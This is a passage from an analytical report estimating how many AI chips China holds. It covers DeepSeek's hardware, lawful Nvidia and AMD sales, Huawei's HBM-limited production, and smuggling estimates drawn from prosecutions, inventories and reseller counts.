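If the transcript is right, though, it strengthens the case that DeepSeek has banned chips. ChinaTalk quotes Liang saying that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". The timing is also suspicious, because more than 10,000 H100e of hardware supposedly arrived in the spring of 2026, after H20 sales had stopped and before H200 deliveries had properly begun. It could have been Chinese chips or second-hand Nvidia ones, but about 4,000 smuggled Blackwells would also account for it.

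That would not confirm the American claim about V4. DeepSeek released the V4 preview in April, so chips that arrived that spring probably came too late for most of its pre-training.

### The planned cluster in Inner Mongolia

TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a much larger fleet of at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, which DeepSeek intends to install at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. The story comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, so the other outlets that repeated it don't provide independent confirmation.

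That is ten times the Huawei allocation in the transcript. At Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's ratio, it would equal about 80,000 to 90,000 H100e, more than four times all the computing power Liang reportedly had in May.

The power requirement is reasonable. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 16,000 Ascends in Huawei's earlier CloudMatrix systems would draw about 23 megawatts, so 160,000 would need roughly 230 megawatts. TechNode says the whole site is planned on the scale of a gigawatt and that these chips would use only part of that power.

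But this is a plan, and the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make, so these chips do not belong in an estimate of DeepSeek's current stock. DeepSeek also reportedly wants to use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them.

### What a share prospectus can add

Company accounts are a better source than leaks. Zhipu and MiniMax, two other Chinese model developers, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish prospectuses with audited accounts. A prospectus can show how much a company spends on computing, though it doesn't have to give a chip count. The company's directors can face legal penalties for false statements in it.

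To turn spending into chips, divide it by the rental price and then by the number of hours in a year. Take a developer that spends $100 million a year on rented chips (a round number for illustration, not a figure from either prospectus). At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3:

$100 million ÷ $2 = 50 million GPU-hours

50 million ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 5,700 chips rented all year

At a rental price of $1.50 per chip per hour, the estimate is 7,600 chips, and at $3 it is 3,800. The price depends on the type of chip and the length of the contract, which may not be listed in a company's accounts. The estimate is also an average over the year, so a company that rented most of its chips in December would have far more than that at the end of the year. Some or all of the chips may also be outside China.

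By the same arithmetic, renting 20,000 H-series chips would cost about $350 million a year. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so an analyst would have to start instead from its equipment purchases and how quickly it writes down the equipment's value.

Those accounts may eventually become public. Fan and Li reported in July that DeepSeek was preparing to list its shares and might file as soon as this year, but according to ChinaTalk, Liang has reportedly delayed the plans since the leak.

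## Counting chips lawfully sold to China and chips made there

Estimating chip counts by dividing money by price works better for companies that sell chips than for companies that rent them. Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD report their revenue every quarter, and since late 2022 nearly everything they could lawfully sell to China has been a model made specifically for that market.

Chinese production is harder to count. Huawei, the largest maker, is not listed on a stock exchange and doesn't publish how many AI chips it makes, so analysts have to work out its output from the silicon and memory it could get.

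### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's quarterly revenue from data-centre computing hardware. It splits this by chip model, mostly using what executives told investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. For the A800 in the first quarter of 2023, Epoch AI's dataset has revenue of $351 million and a price of $12,000:

$351 million ÷ $12,000 = 29,250 chips

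Doubt about the inputs widens this to between 22,000 and 38,000 chips. The central figure equals about 9,200 H100e.

The price is the main uncertainty, because Nvidia doesn't publish one. For the H20, Epoch AI uses a range of $10,000 to $15,000 in 2024 and $10,000 to $13,000 in 2025, based on press reports. As a rough check, analysts put 2024 sales at about a million H20s, and Nvidia sold another $4.6 billion worth in spring 2025, or about 400,000 chips at $11,400 each. The total of about 1.4 million is close to the 1.5 million in ChinaTalk's count.

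Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also gave figures that can be used to test the whole method. He said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million, so it was about 8% too high for Hoppers and 15% too low for Blackwells.

AMD's AI chip sales are harder to estimate because the company reports them together with ordinary server processors. Epoch AI has to infer the AI share from occasional remarks, such as AMD's statement that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024.

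ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data for its April 2026 tally of lawful purchases:

| Chip | Number sold to China | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,400 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,200 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,400 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 223,700 |
| AMD MI250X | 3,000 | 600 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 21,500 |
| Total | 1,966,000 | about 460,000 |

The 90% interval is 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. ChinaTalk is most confident in this part of its count. The top of the range is less than one and a half times the bottom, compared with seven times for smuggled chips.

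ChinaTalk attributes most of the remaining uncertainty to the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide, so estimators have to guess how many went to China. But the H20's price matters too. If it averaged $10,000 instead of $12,000, the same revenue would mean 20% more chips, adding about 45,000 H100e. The A100 count would have to be more than 70% too low to add as much.

The MI308X row looks wrong. It implies that each chip is worth 0.66 H100e, more than four times as much as an H20, although AMD designed it to meet the same export limits. Epoch AI also says it is unclear whether AMD ever shipped the chip in high volume. If the MI308X is no faster than an H20, the total falls by only 17,000 H100e.

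These figures also count every chip sold, including any that no longer work. Epoch AI thinks AI chips probably last three to six years, so some of the A100s from 2020 may already have stopped working.

### The ingredients of a Chinese chip

A finished AI chip is a package containing several stacks of memory and one or more logic dies, which are the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Factories print many dies on each silicon wafer, and the share that work is called the yield. The memory is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory dies stacked so that data can move in and out quickly. Whichever of these parts runs out first limits production.

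Most of China's advanced logic dies come from SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put SMIC's yield below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

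Huawei's Ascend 910C needs two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and a standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 of them. Suppose SMIC gave Huawei 20,000 wafers a month and 40% of the dies worked:

20,000 × 80 × 40% = 640,000 working dies a month

That is enough for 3.8 million 910Cs a year. (SemiAnalysis says that 20,000 wafers a month would yield "millions" of dies a month, but that many wafers only have room for 1.6 million. It probably meant a year.)

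Huawei also had a large stockpile of foreign dies. SemiAnalysis estimates that it got more than 2.9 million from TSMC through intermediaries, in violation of US export controls. One intermediary was the Chinese firm Sophgo. TSMC says it complied with the rules.

Memory is scarcer. According to SemiAnalysis, China obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Seven million of those arrived in the month between the announcement of American controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline. A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million chips.

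### One estimate, step by step

Epoch AI's September 2026 report estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, based on how many each source of memory could support.

The foreign stockpile comes first. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks went to Huawei, at 16 gigabytes (GB) each:

13 million × 16 GB × 80% ≈ 166 million GB

It then subtracts what Huawei had already used, for about 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. It also assumes that a fifth of the chips failed during packaging:

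(300,000 × 64 GB + 610,000 × 128 GB) ÷ 80% ≈ 122 million GB

That leaves about 45 million GB of HBM, enough to try making 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it thinks smuggled HBM met some of the demand in 2025, leaving more in the stockpile.

The full estimate looks like this:

| Source of memory | Chip | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
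| Foreign stockpile, including the part spared by smuggling | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

The 950PR figure, half of the total, comes from a press report of what Huawei plans to ship, not a calculation from inputs. The stockpile figure depends heavily on Huawei's 80% share of the foreign HBM. With a 70% share, Huawei's leftover HBM would support about 150,000 chips instead of 280,000, and with 90%, about 410,000.

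The smuggling figures are even less certain. Two distributors of Samsung's memory, CoAsia and Faraday, allegedly helped smuggle high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. Epoch AI estimates the amount by treating their unusually high revenue as smuggling revenue and dividing it by an assumed price of $15 per GB, a result it calls "highly speculative". If no HBM was smuggled, the estimated total falls by 230,000 chips.

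In this estimate, Huawei could get far more logic dies from SMIC than it has HBM to put beside them. The 950 uses two smaller dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and roughly 140 of those fit on a wafer. At a 40% yield and with the same packaging losses, making all 1.5 million Ascends would take about 6,700 wafers a month, or 11% of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have in 2026.

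That shortage also explains why Huawei gave the 950PR slower memory and saved the HBM for the 950DT. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading prompts, which depends less on memory speed.

### News about Chinese memory

The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM now looks optimistic. In November 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, CXMT was making HBM2 and was more than two generations behind its foreign rivals. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August that the company had since begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type in many current Nvidia chips.

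By late October, CXMT had not started mass production but was planning to, despite yields of only 20% to 30%, according to Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, says CXMT meant to start within two months and gives a yield of about 70% for the South Korean maker SK Hynix. At a yield of 25%, CXMT has to make almost three times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number that work.

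According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese company was yet producing HBM in volume on 25 November. But Huawei is shipping HBM under its own name without saying who makes it. The maker could be CXMT, XMC or a company outside China, which matters for forecasts because foreign supplies may run out. If Chinese HBM contributed nothing this year, Epoch AI's total would fall to 1.26 million chips.

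Huawei admits that it can't meet demand. It recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, blaming tight component supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

In September, Huawei brought forward the launch of its next generation of AI chips. According to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), the Ascend 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the 960DT, the training version, is coming three quarters early, but that capacity is still short. These chips don't belong in any count yet, because launch dates give little indication of volume.

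### What teardowns establish

In a teardown, engineers open a chip's package and examine the parts. Markings and circuit layouts can show who made each one. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, that found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung or SK Hynix. Blablová and Rahman describe a similar finding for the 910B, whose dies were the same as ones TSMC had officially made for Sophgo.

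Teardowns are the best evidence that Huawei relied on foreign parts, because they don't depend on anonymous sources. But a teardown covers only the chips examined. Finding TSMC dies in one 910C doesn't rule out SMIC dies in others, and engineers would need many samples from different production dates to estimate the proportions.

The evidence about the 950's memory is weaker because Epoch AI had only a purported photograph, which shows what look like memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

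### Why estimates of Huawei's output differ

The estimates for 2025 are a long way apart:

| Source | Huawei AI chips in 2025 |
|---|---|
| US Commerce Department official, June 2025 | 200,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000 to 400,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, middle scenario | 400,000 |
| Bernstein, an investment research firm | 700,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high scenario | 800,000 |
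| Epoch AI | 800,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 |

The scenarios from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, appear in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025. The two high estimates at the bottom are not independent, because Epoch AI relied on SemiAnalysis for the 910C, the chip that makes up most of the total.

Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce figure of 200,000 may cover only chips made entirely in China, in which case it could be consistent with a total of 805,000. By SemiAnalysis's unit counts, Huawei needed about 2 million logic dies for all the chips it made in 2024 and 2025, and it had 2.9 million from TSMC, so in principle it could have made them all without SMIC.

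Estimates also differ in whether they count dies or finished chips. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of memory. In its September 2025 report, however, SemiAnalysis estimated that Chinese high-bandwidth memory could support 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips in 2026, and it put the 2025 figure at 805,000. McGuire may have used an older estimate or put the number in the wrong year.

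SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign high-bandwidth memory. It mentioned slower memory as an alternative but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models. Half of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate use that slower kind of memory.

Those 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100e, up from about 530,000 in 2025. Computing power rises by only two-thirds while production nearly doubles, because the new 950 is rated at half an H100, compared with almost 0.8 for the 910C. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100e, so Huawei's total would be just under 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, it would be at most 6%.

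McGuire's high scenario also gives Huawei about 4% in 2026, from 2 million chips. The dispute over Huawei's output therefore hardly affects whether it is catching Nvidia, but it matters a great deal for estimates of China's own stock. Even if all of them were 910Cs, 200,000 chips would be worth only about 155,000 H100e, some 375,000 less than Epoch AI's figure for 2025. That gap equals four-fifths of the computing power China lawfully bought from Nvidia and AMD.

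### The other Chinese makers

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of ChinaTalk's domestic total. T-Head and Kunlunxin are the chip businesses of the internet companies Alibaba and Baidu, respectively. Cambricon and Hygon are specialist chip firms.

| Maker | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 700,800 |
| T-Head | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
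| Kunlunxin | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Five smaller makers | 195,000 | 36,700 |
| Total | 2,445,000 | about 904,000 |

The 90% interval is 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e. ChinaTalk published the tally in April 2026, but its Huawei numbers match Epoch AI's for 2024 and 2025 combined, and several of the smaller makers' figures stop in mid-2025. The tally appears to include none of the new Ascend 950s.

Company filings can improve these numbers considerably. Cambricon sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025, according to its annual report. Some were cheap chips for small devices, which brought in 3.39 million yuan. Epoch AI estimates from the previous year's sales that these sold for 471 yuan each, which implies about 7,200 of them. Subtracting them leaves about 110,000 of the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main AI chip.

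Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 is about 25,000 Siyuan 590s. Cambricon's largest customer provided 79% of its revenue that year, and separate reports say that ByteDance, widely thought to be that customer, bought about 20,000. That is 80% of 25,000, which is consistent with the revenue share. Epoch AI's total for the two years is about 135,000 chips, well below ChinaTalk's 170,000. ChinaTalk may have included older models or early 2026 sales.

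More prospectuses should follow, since several of the smaller makers plan to list their shares. Huawei's numbers will remain the largest source of error.

### Do the chips reach their rated speed?

All these conversions use advertised speeds. DeepSeek's tests put the 910C at 60% of an H100, but ChinaTalk's conversion gives it 77%.

Blablová and Rahman read the test result as 60% of the H100's *rated* speed, which would mean that the 910C reached about 80% of its own rating. But the H100 itself reached only 70% to 75% of its rating in SemiAnalysis's benchmarks. Huawei's chip is unlikely to have come closer to its rating than Nvidia's did, given that developers complain of bugs and crashes in Huawei's software. DeepSeek more likely compared the speeds that both chips achieved in practice.

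If so, ChinaTalk's 650,000 910Cs are worth 390,000 H100e instead of 499,000, and the domestic total drops to about 795,000. Large training runs could widen the gap further, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks without failing. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, but they still couldn't complete a run.

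## Estimating how many chips are smuggled

Smuggled chips are the least documented part of China's chip stock. Estimators start from prosecutions and press investigations of diversion, the redirecting of chips from a lawful buyer or destination to a forbidden one. They then scale up the total to allow for undiscovered smuggling. Most of the final number comes from that scaling, and most of the known cases are still only allegations.

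### The Supermicro case

The largest case involves Supermicro, a California company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. They allege that a front company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers and that brokers sent most of them on to China. Supermicro is not a defendant.

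The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls and obstruction of justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty (Gerut, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, 2026). His trial has reportedly moved from November to March 2027.

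Sun's plea is strong evidence of smuggling, but it doesn't show how much there was. Prosecutors specifically tie only $510 million worth of servers, from April and May 2025, to China. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. At the same rate, $510 million comes to about 29,000 H100e. The argument for counting the rest is that the front company had nowhere to store or use so many servers, and that prosecutors say most of them went to China.

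### Megaspeed's missing chips

The second-largest case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, though nobody has yet proved that any of its chips went to China. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000 as possibly diverted. It assumes that 80% of them were B200s, which puts the total computing power of the 50,000 chips at about 111,000 H100e.

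A chip missing from an inventory might be in China, but it might also be in a warehouse, in transit or at a site that Nvidia didn't count. If it is in a Malaysian data centre serving Chinese customers, it is rented, not smuggled.

The US government has been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. In June 2025, American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put it on its "no sell" list, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

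On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but didn't state in the rule that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. Singapore is still investigating the company, but it released the former chief executive after finding no basis for prosecution, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

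Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips. The census could settle the question if Megaspeed publishes the results.

On 8 December, prosecutors accused Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company that works with Megaspeed, of conspiring to divert Nvidia servers to China, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China*. The same day, prosecutors in Manhattan announced new charges against three people (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026).

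Epoch AI may have counted some servers twice, because it assumed that Megaspeed and Supermicro's front company were different businesses. The Megaspeed and Supermicro cases are in the same court, and a superseding indictment replaces an earlier one. If prosecutors have joined the cases, some of the same servers may appear in both.

### Smaller and newer cases

The best-established quantity is the 1,776 H100s that a company called Hao Global handled. According to a plea deal, these chips are believed to have reached China. They make up only 0.6% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of cases.

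Prosecutors in Florida say two men set up a fake property company in Tampa and shipped 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. Those chips amount to only about 126 H100e. Gerut reports that law enforcement stopped two more attempts by the same group, one involving ten supercomputers and the other 50 H200s.

Some alleged smuggling schemes failed before any chips moved. Three people charged in March 2026 had allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million to divert to China, with a Thai company posing as the customer. A company's compliance checks blocked the order, and a second attempt also failed. Epoch AI rightly leaves out cases in which the diversion is known to have failed.

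Prosecutors have brought more cases since Epoch AI published its count in April. On 1 October, federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). At the average price and mix of chips in the Supermicro case, $300 million would buy about 17,000 H100e.

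In November, Singapore charged a fifth person in a fraud case over Nvidia servers, with 41 counts involving 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Epoch AI's list seems to include the case already, because two of its entries, worth $140 million and $250 million, add up to $390 million. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the same total for the Singapore case.

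Customs seizures are much smaller than the diversion alleged in the Supermicro case. Malaysian customs officers stopped 72 server units worth S$16.7 million at Kuala Lumpur airport in June, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). They stopped another shipment, worth US$12.2 million, in October, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Together the two shipments were worth about US$25 million, or a hundredth of what the Supermicro defendants allegedly diverted.

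### From allegations to an estimate

Epoch AI estimates smuggling up to the end of 2025 in two ways. The diversion side of its model starts with chips that left lawful channels outside China, and the resale side starts with the market inside China. Every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should be about the same.

The diversion side begins with this list:

| Case | Chips | H100e | Status in late 2026 |
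|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | One guilty plea; co-founder denies the charges |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Alleged; one associate charged |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| Florida | 400 | 126 | Prosecutors' account, as of May |
| Eight others | about 26,000 | about 26,000 | Mixed; several rest on press reports |
| Total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 | |

(The rows are rounded, so they don't add up exactly.)

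Epoch AI then makes two adjustments. It assumes that about 80% of what prosecutors and journalists reported is accurate, and that only about 25% of all smuggling has come to light. That second figure is the detection rate. With those two numbers alone, the sum would be:

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 902,000 H100e

But the model's median for the diversion side is only about 530,000, mainly because Epoch AI also discounts the two biggest cases individually. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips. Taking the middle of each range cuts the list from 282,000 to about 190,000 H100e, and the same calculation then gives about 608,000. The remaining gap probably comes from how values are distributed within the ranges, because multiplying middle values doesn't always give the middle of the result.

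The detection rate matters far more than any of these discounts. Epoch AI isn't consistent about it, giving a range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. The table shows what each rate would mean, with the 80% accuracy figure applied throughout:

| Detection rate | H100e, using the full list | H100e, after discounting the two big cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,256,000 | 1,520,000 |
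| 25% | 902,000 | 608,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 | 253,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the diversion side is 180,000 to 1.6 million H100e, almost the same as the range in the right-hand column. So nearly all the uncertainty could come from this one input, and nobody has measured it for chips.

Epoch AI based its 25% detection rate partly on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that the rate is fairly high because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover that person's earlier shipments. But investigations take years, and the public indictment came long after BIS blocked Supermicro shipments to the front company. Some of the smuggling from 2025 may be under investigation now.

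A 25% detection rate also implies that three times as much smuggling is hidden as has been found. Supermicro and Megaspeed make up about nine-tenths of the known total, so either several more operations of that size or a great many small ones remain undiscovered. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the undiscovered part is about 400,000 H100e, more than 20 times the size of the new California case.

Using a fixed detection rate causes another problem. Each newly alleged H100e adds 0.8 ÷ 0.25, or 3.2 H100e, to the estimate, so if the US hired more investigators and they found more smuggling, the estimate would rise even if smugglers were moving no more chips. The detection rate should rise too, but it is hard to say by how much.

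Epoch AI says it is "almost certain" that smugglers moved more than 300,000 H100-equivalents, which seems too strong. The known cases add up to only about 150,000 after Epoch's own discounts, so the claim depends on at least that many more having been smuggled undetected.

### Counting the sellers inside China

Estimates based on resale multiply the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells, so they don't need a detection rate. Outsiders can find sellers because selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11.

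For 2024, Epoch AI borrowed its ranges from Grunewald and Fist: 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints, in proportional terms, are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips, which give:

75 × 1,565 ≈ 117,000 chips

Both ranges are very wide. The total would be under 8,000 chips with both inputs at their lowest values and 1.8 million with both at their highest.

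Epoch AI then adds chips that buyers import without a dealer. It assumes dealers handle about 82% of the trade, which raises the total by about a fifth.

For 2025, Epoch AI widened its estimate of the number of sellers to between 20 and 200, because journalists had published less about how many there were. It also allowed for much bigger sellers while the H20 was banned, based on a Financial Times investigation. The investigation found that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China between April and July 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. One dealer, Gate of the Era, reportedly accounted for almost $400 million of this. At the same average price, that is about 9,600 chips in three months, or nearly 40,000 a year, and Epoch AI used 40,000 as its upper limit for a seller during the ban.

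The resale evidence gives a median estimate of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. This overlaps heavily with the estimate from diversion evidence, but the two are not fully independent, which makes their agreement less meaningful. Five cases appear in both sets of evidence, and some of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale may also be in the Supermicro indictment. The newspaper repeatedly mentioned Supermicro servers, and the $510 million that prosecutors tied to China falls in the same few months.

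Epoch AI takes a weighted average of the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on diversion. The result is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined median is higher than 615,000, the midpoint of the two medians, because both estimates have a long tail of very large results, and averaging their random draws pulls the median up. Averaging also narrows the interval, so its low end is above the low end of either estimate. The narrower interval would be justified if the two estimates were independent, but they share evidence, so the true figure is more likely to be below 290,000 than the interval suggests.

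### Three estimates that share their inputs

The other two main estimates come from CNAS and ChinaTalk. Grunewald and Fist estimated for CNAS that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of roughly 17,500 to 780,000. They modelled small shell companies that buy from resellers, as well as cloud companies that buy chips openly and pass some on.

As a rough check, they searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards:

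57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 ≈ 98,000 chips

That seems to support an estimate in the hundreds of thousands, but Grunewald and Fist admit the data are patchy and some listings are probably fake. Several dealers could also be advertising the same chips.

ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure for 2024 and added its own simulation for 2025:

140,000 + 312,000 = 452,000 H100e

ChinaTalk treats every chip in the first number as an H100 or H200, but CNAS assumed that about a third were older A100s. Epoch AI's conversion puts the CNAS estimate at only 103,000 H100 equivalents. Using that figure lowers ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

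| Estimate | 2024, H100e | 2025, H100e | Total, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (from CNAS) | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

(Epoch AI's yearly figures are medians, which don't have to add up to the median for both years.)

For 2025, Epoch AI's chip count is only about 30% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its H100e figure is 54% higher. Epoch AI assumes that roughly half the smuggled chips were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100e. The Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times report support a large share of Blackwells, though nobody has a representative sample.

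These three estimates can't confirm one another. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS result directly, Epoch AI takes its ranges for sellers and sales from CNAS, and all three rely on the same few press investigations. If the newspapers overestimated the number of real dealers, all three would probably be too high.

A single news story can substantially change estimates of chip smuggling. Before the Supermicro indictment was reported, ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 was 240,000 H100-equivalents. Its analyst then raised the lower bound on smuggling, which increased the median by 30%, to 312,000.

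That adjustment may be right. An estimate that allows for undiscovered smuggling already includes some cases that will later come to light, so a newly found case should raise the total only if it is bigger than expected. The Supermicro case probably was, since Epoch AI's figure for the servers is more than half of ChinaTalk's previous estimate for the whole year.

### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia says it insists that its partners follow the export rules, and that its own checks have helped prosecutors catch would-be smugglers. In a statement to Gerut, the company called diversion "a recipe for failure" because Nvidia provides no service or support for smuggled systems.

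Nvidia has an interest in saying this because, as Grunewald and Fist note, widespread smuggling could lead the US to restrict sales to the countries that smugglers use. Its denials also became less credible in August, when Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly forging documents to cover up illegal server exports. The nine include a senior Nvidia manager, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). That is an accusation against one employee, and it doesn't show that the company approved.

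The argument about quality deserves more weight, because a large training cluster needs constant repairs and software updates, and the newest systems are harder to maintain than a single server. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how useful smuggled chips are in large clusters or how easily engineers outside Nvidia can fix them.

Buyers keep paying prices for smuggled chips that they would hardly pay for machines that didn't run. One broker arranged an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each including the servers. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, although Grunewald and Fist found that the markup was small in 2024. Grunewald and Fist also found Chinese-built servers on sale with banned Nvidia chips inside, so at least some local firms know how to assemble the hardware. And if the US official who said that DeepSeek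 trained a model on Blackwells was right, smuggled chips can do the most demanding work.

This affects how much computing the chips in China provide, not how many there are. The three estimates make no deduction for smuggled chips that are broken or idle.

### What inspections and location checks can reveal

US officials can do an end-use check, which means visiting a foreign buyer to see whether the chips are where they should be. But Chinese law and an agreement between the two countries limit what the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can investigate inside China. Inspectors can therefore usually establish only that chips are missing from a place outside China.

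There are very few inspectors. Grunewald and Fist reported in June 2025 that BIS had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. One of them covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, where most of the alleged front companies operate. As of May 2024, BIS reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers.

BIS's enforcement budget was about $55 million in 2024, less than half the value of that order for 2,400 chips. Congress has since approved another $44 million for the agency, and the Trump administration has asked for 1,077 positions in 2027, which Gerut says would double the workforce for export controls.

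Smugglers have also learned to fool inspectors. Prosecutors say that Sun helped set up "dummy" servers for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China. Surveillance footage allegedly shows him and another man peeling serial-number stickers off with a hair dryer and putting them on the dummies (Patel 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

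The buyer of the 2,400 H100s had to pass an inspection by Nvidia. The buyer's broker set up a Malaysian shell company with a website, rented space in a data centre and kept the chips there for some weeks before sending them on to China. Even an honest inspector who counted every chip could have been wrong about their final destination.

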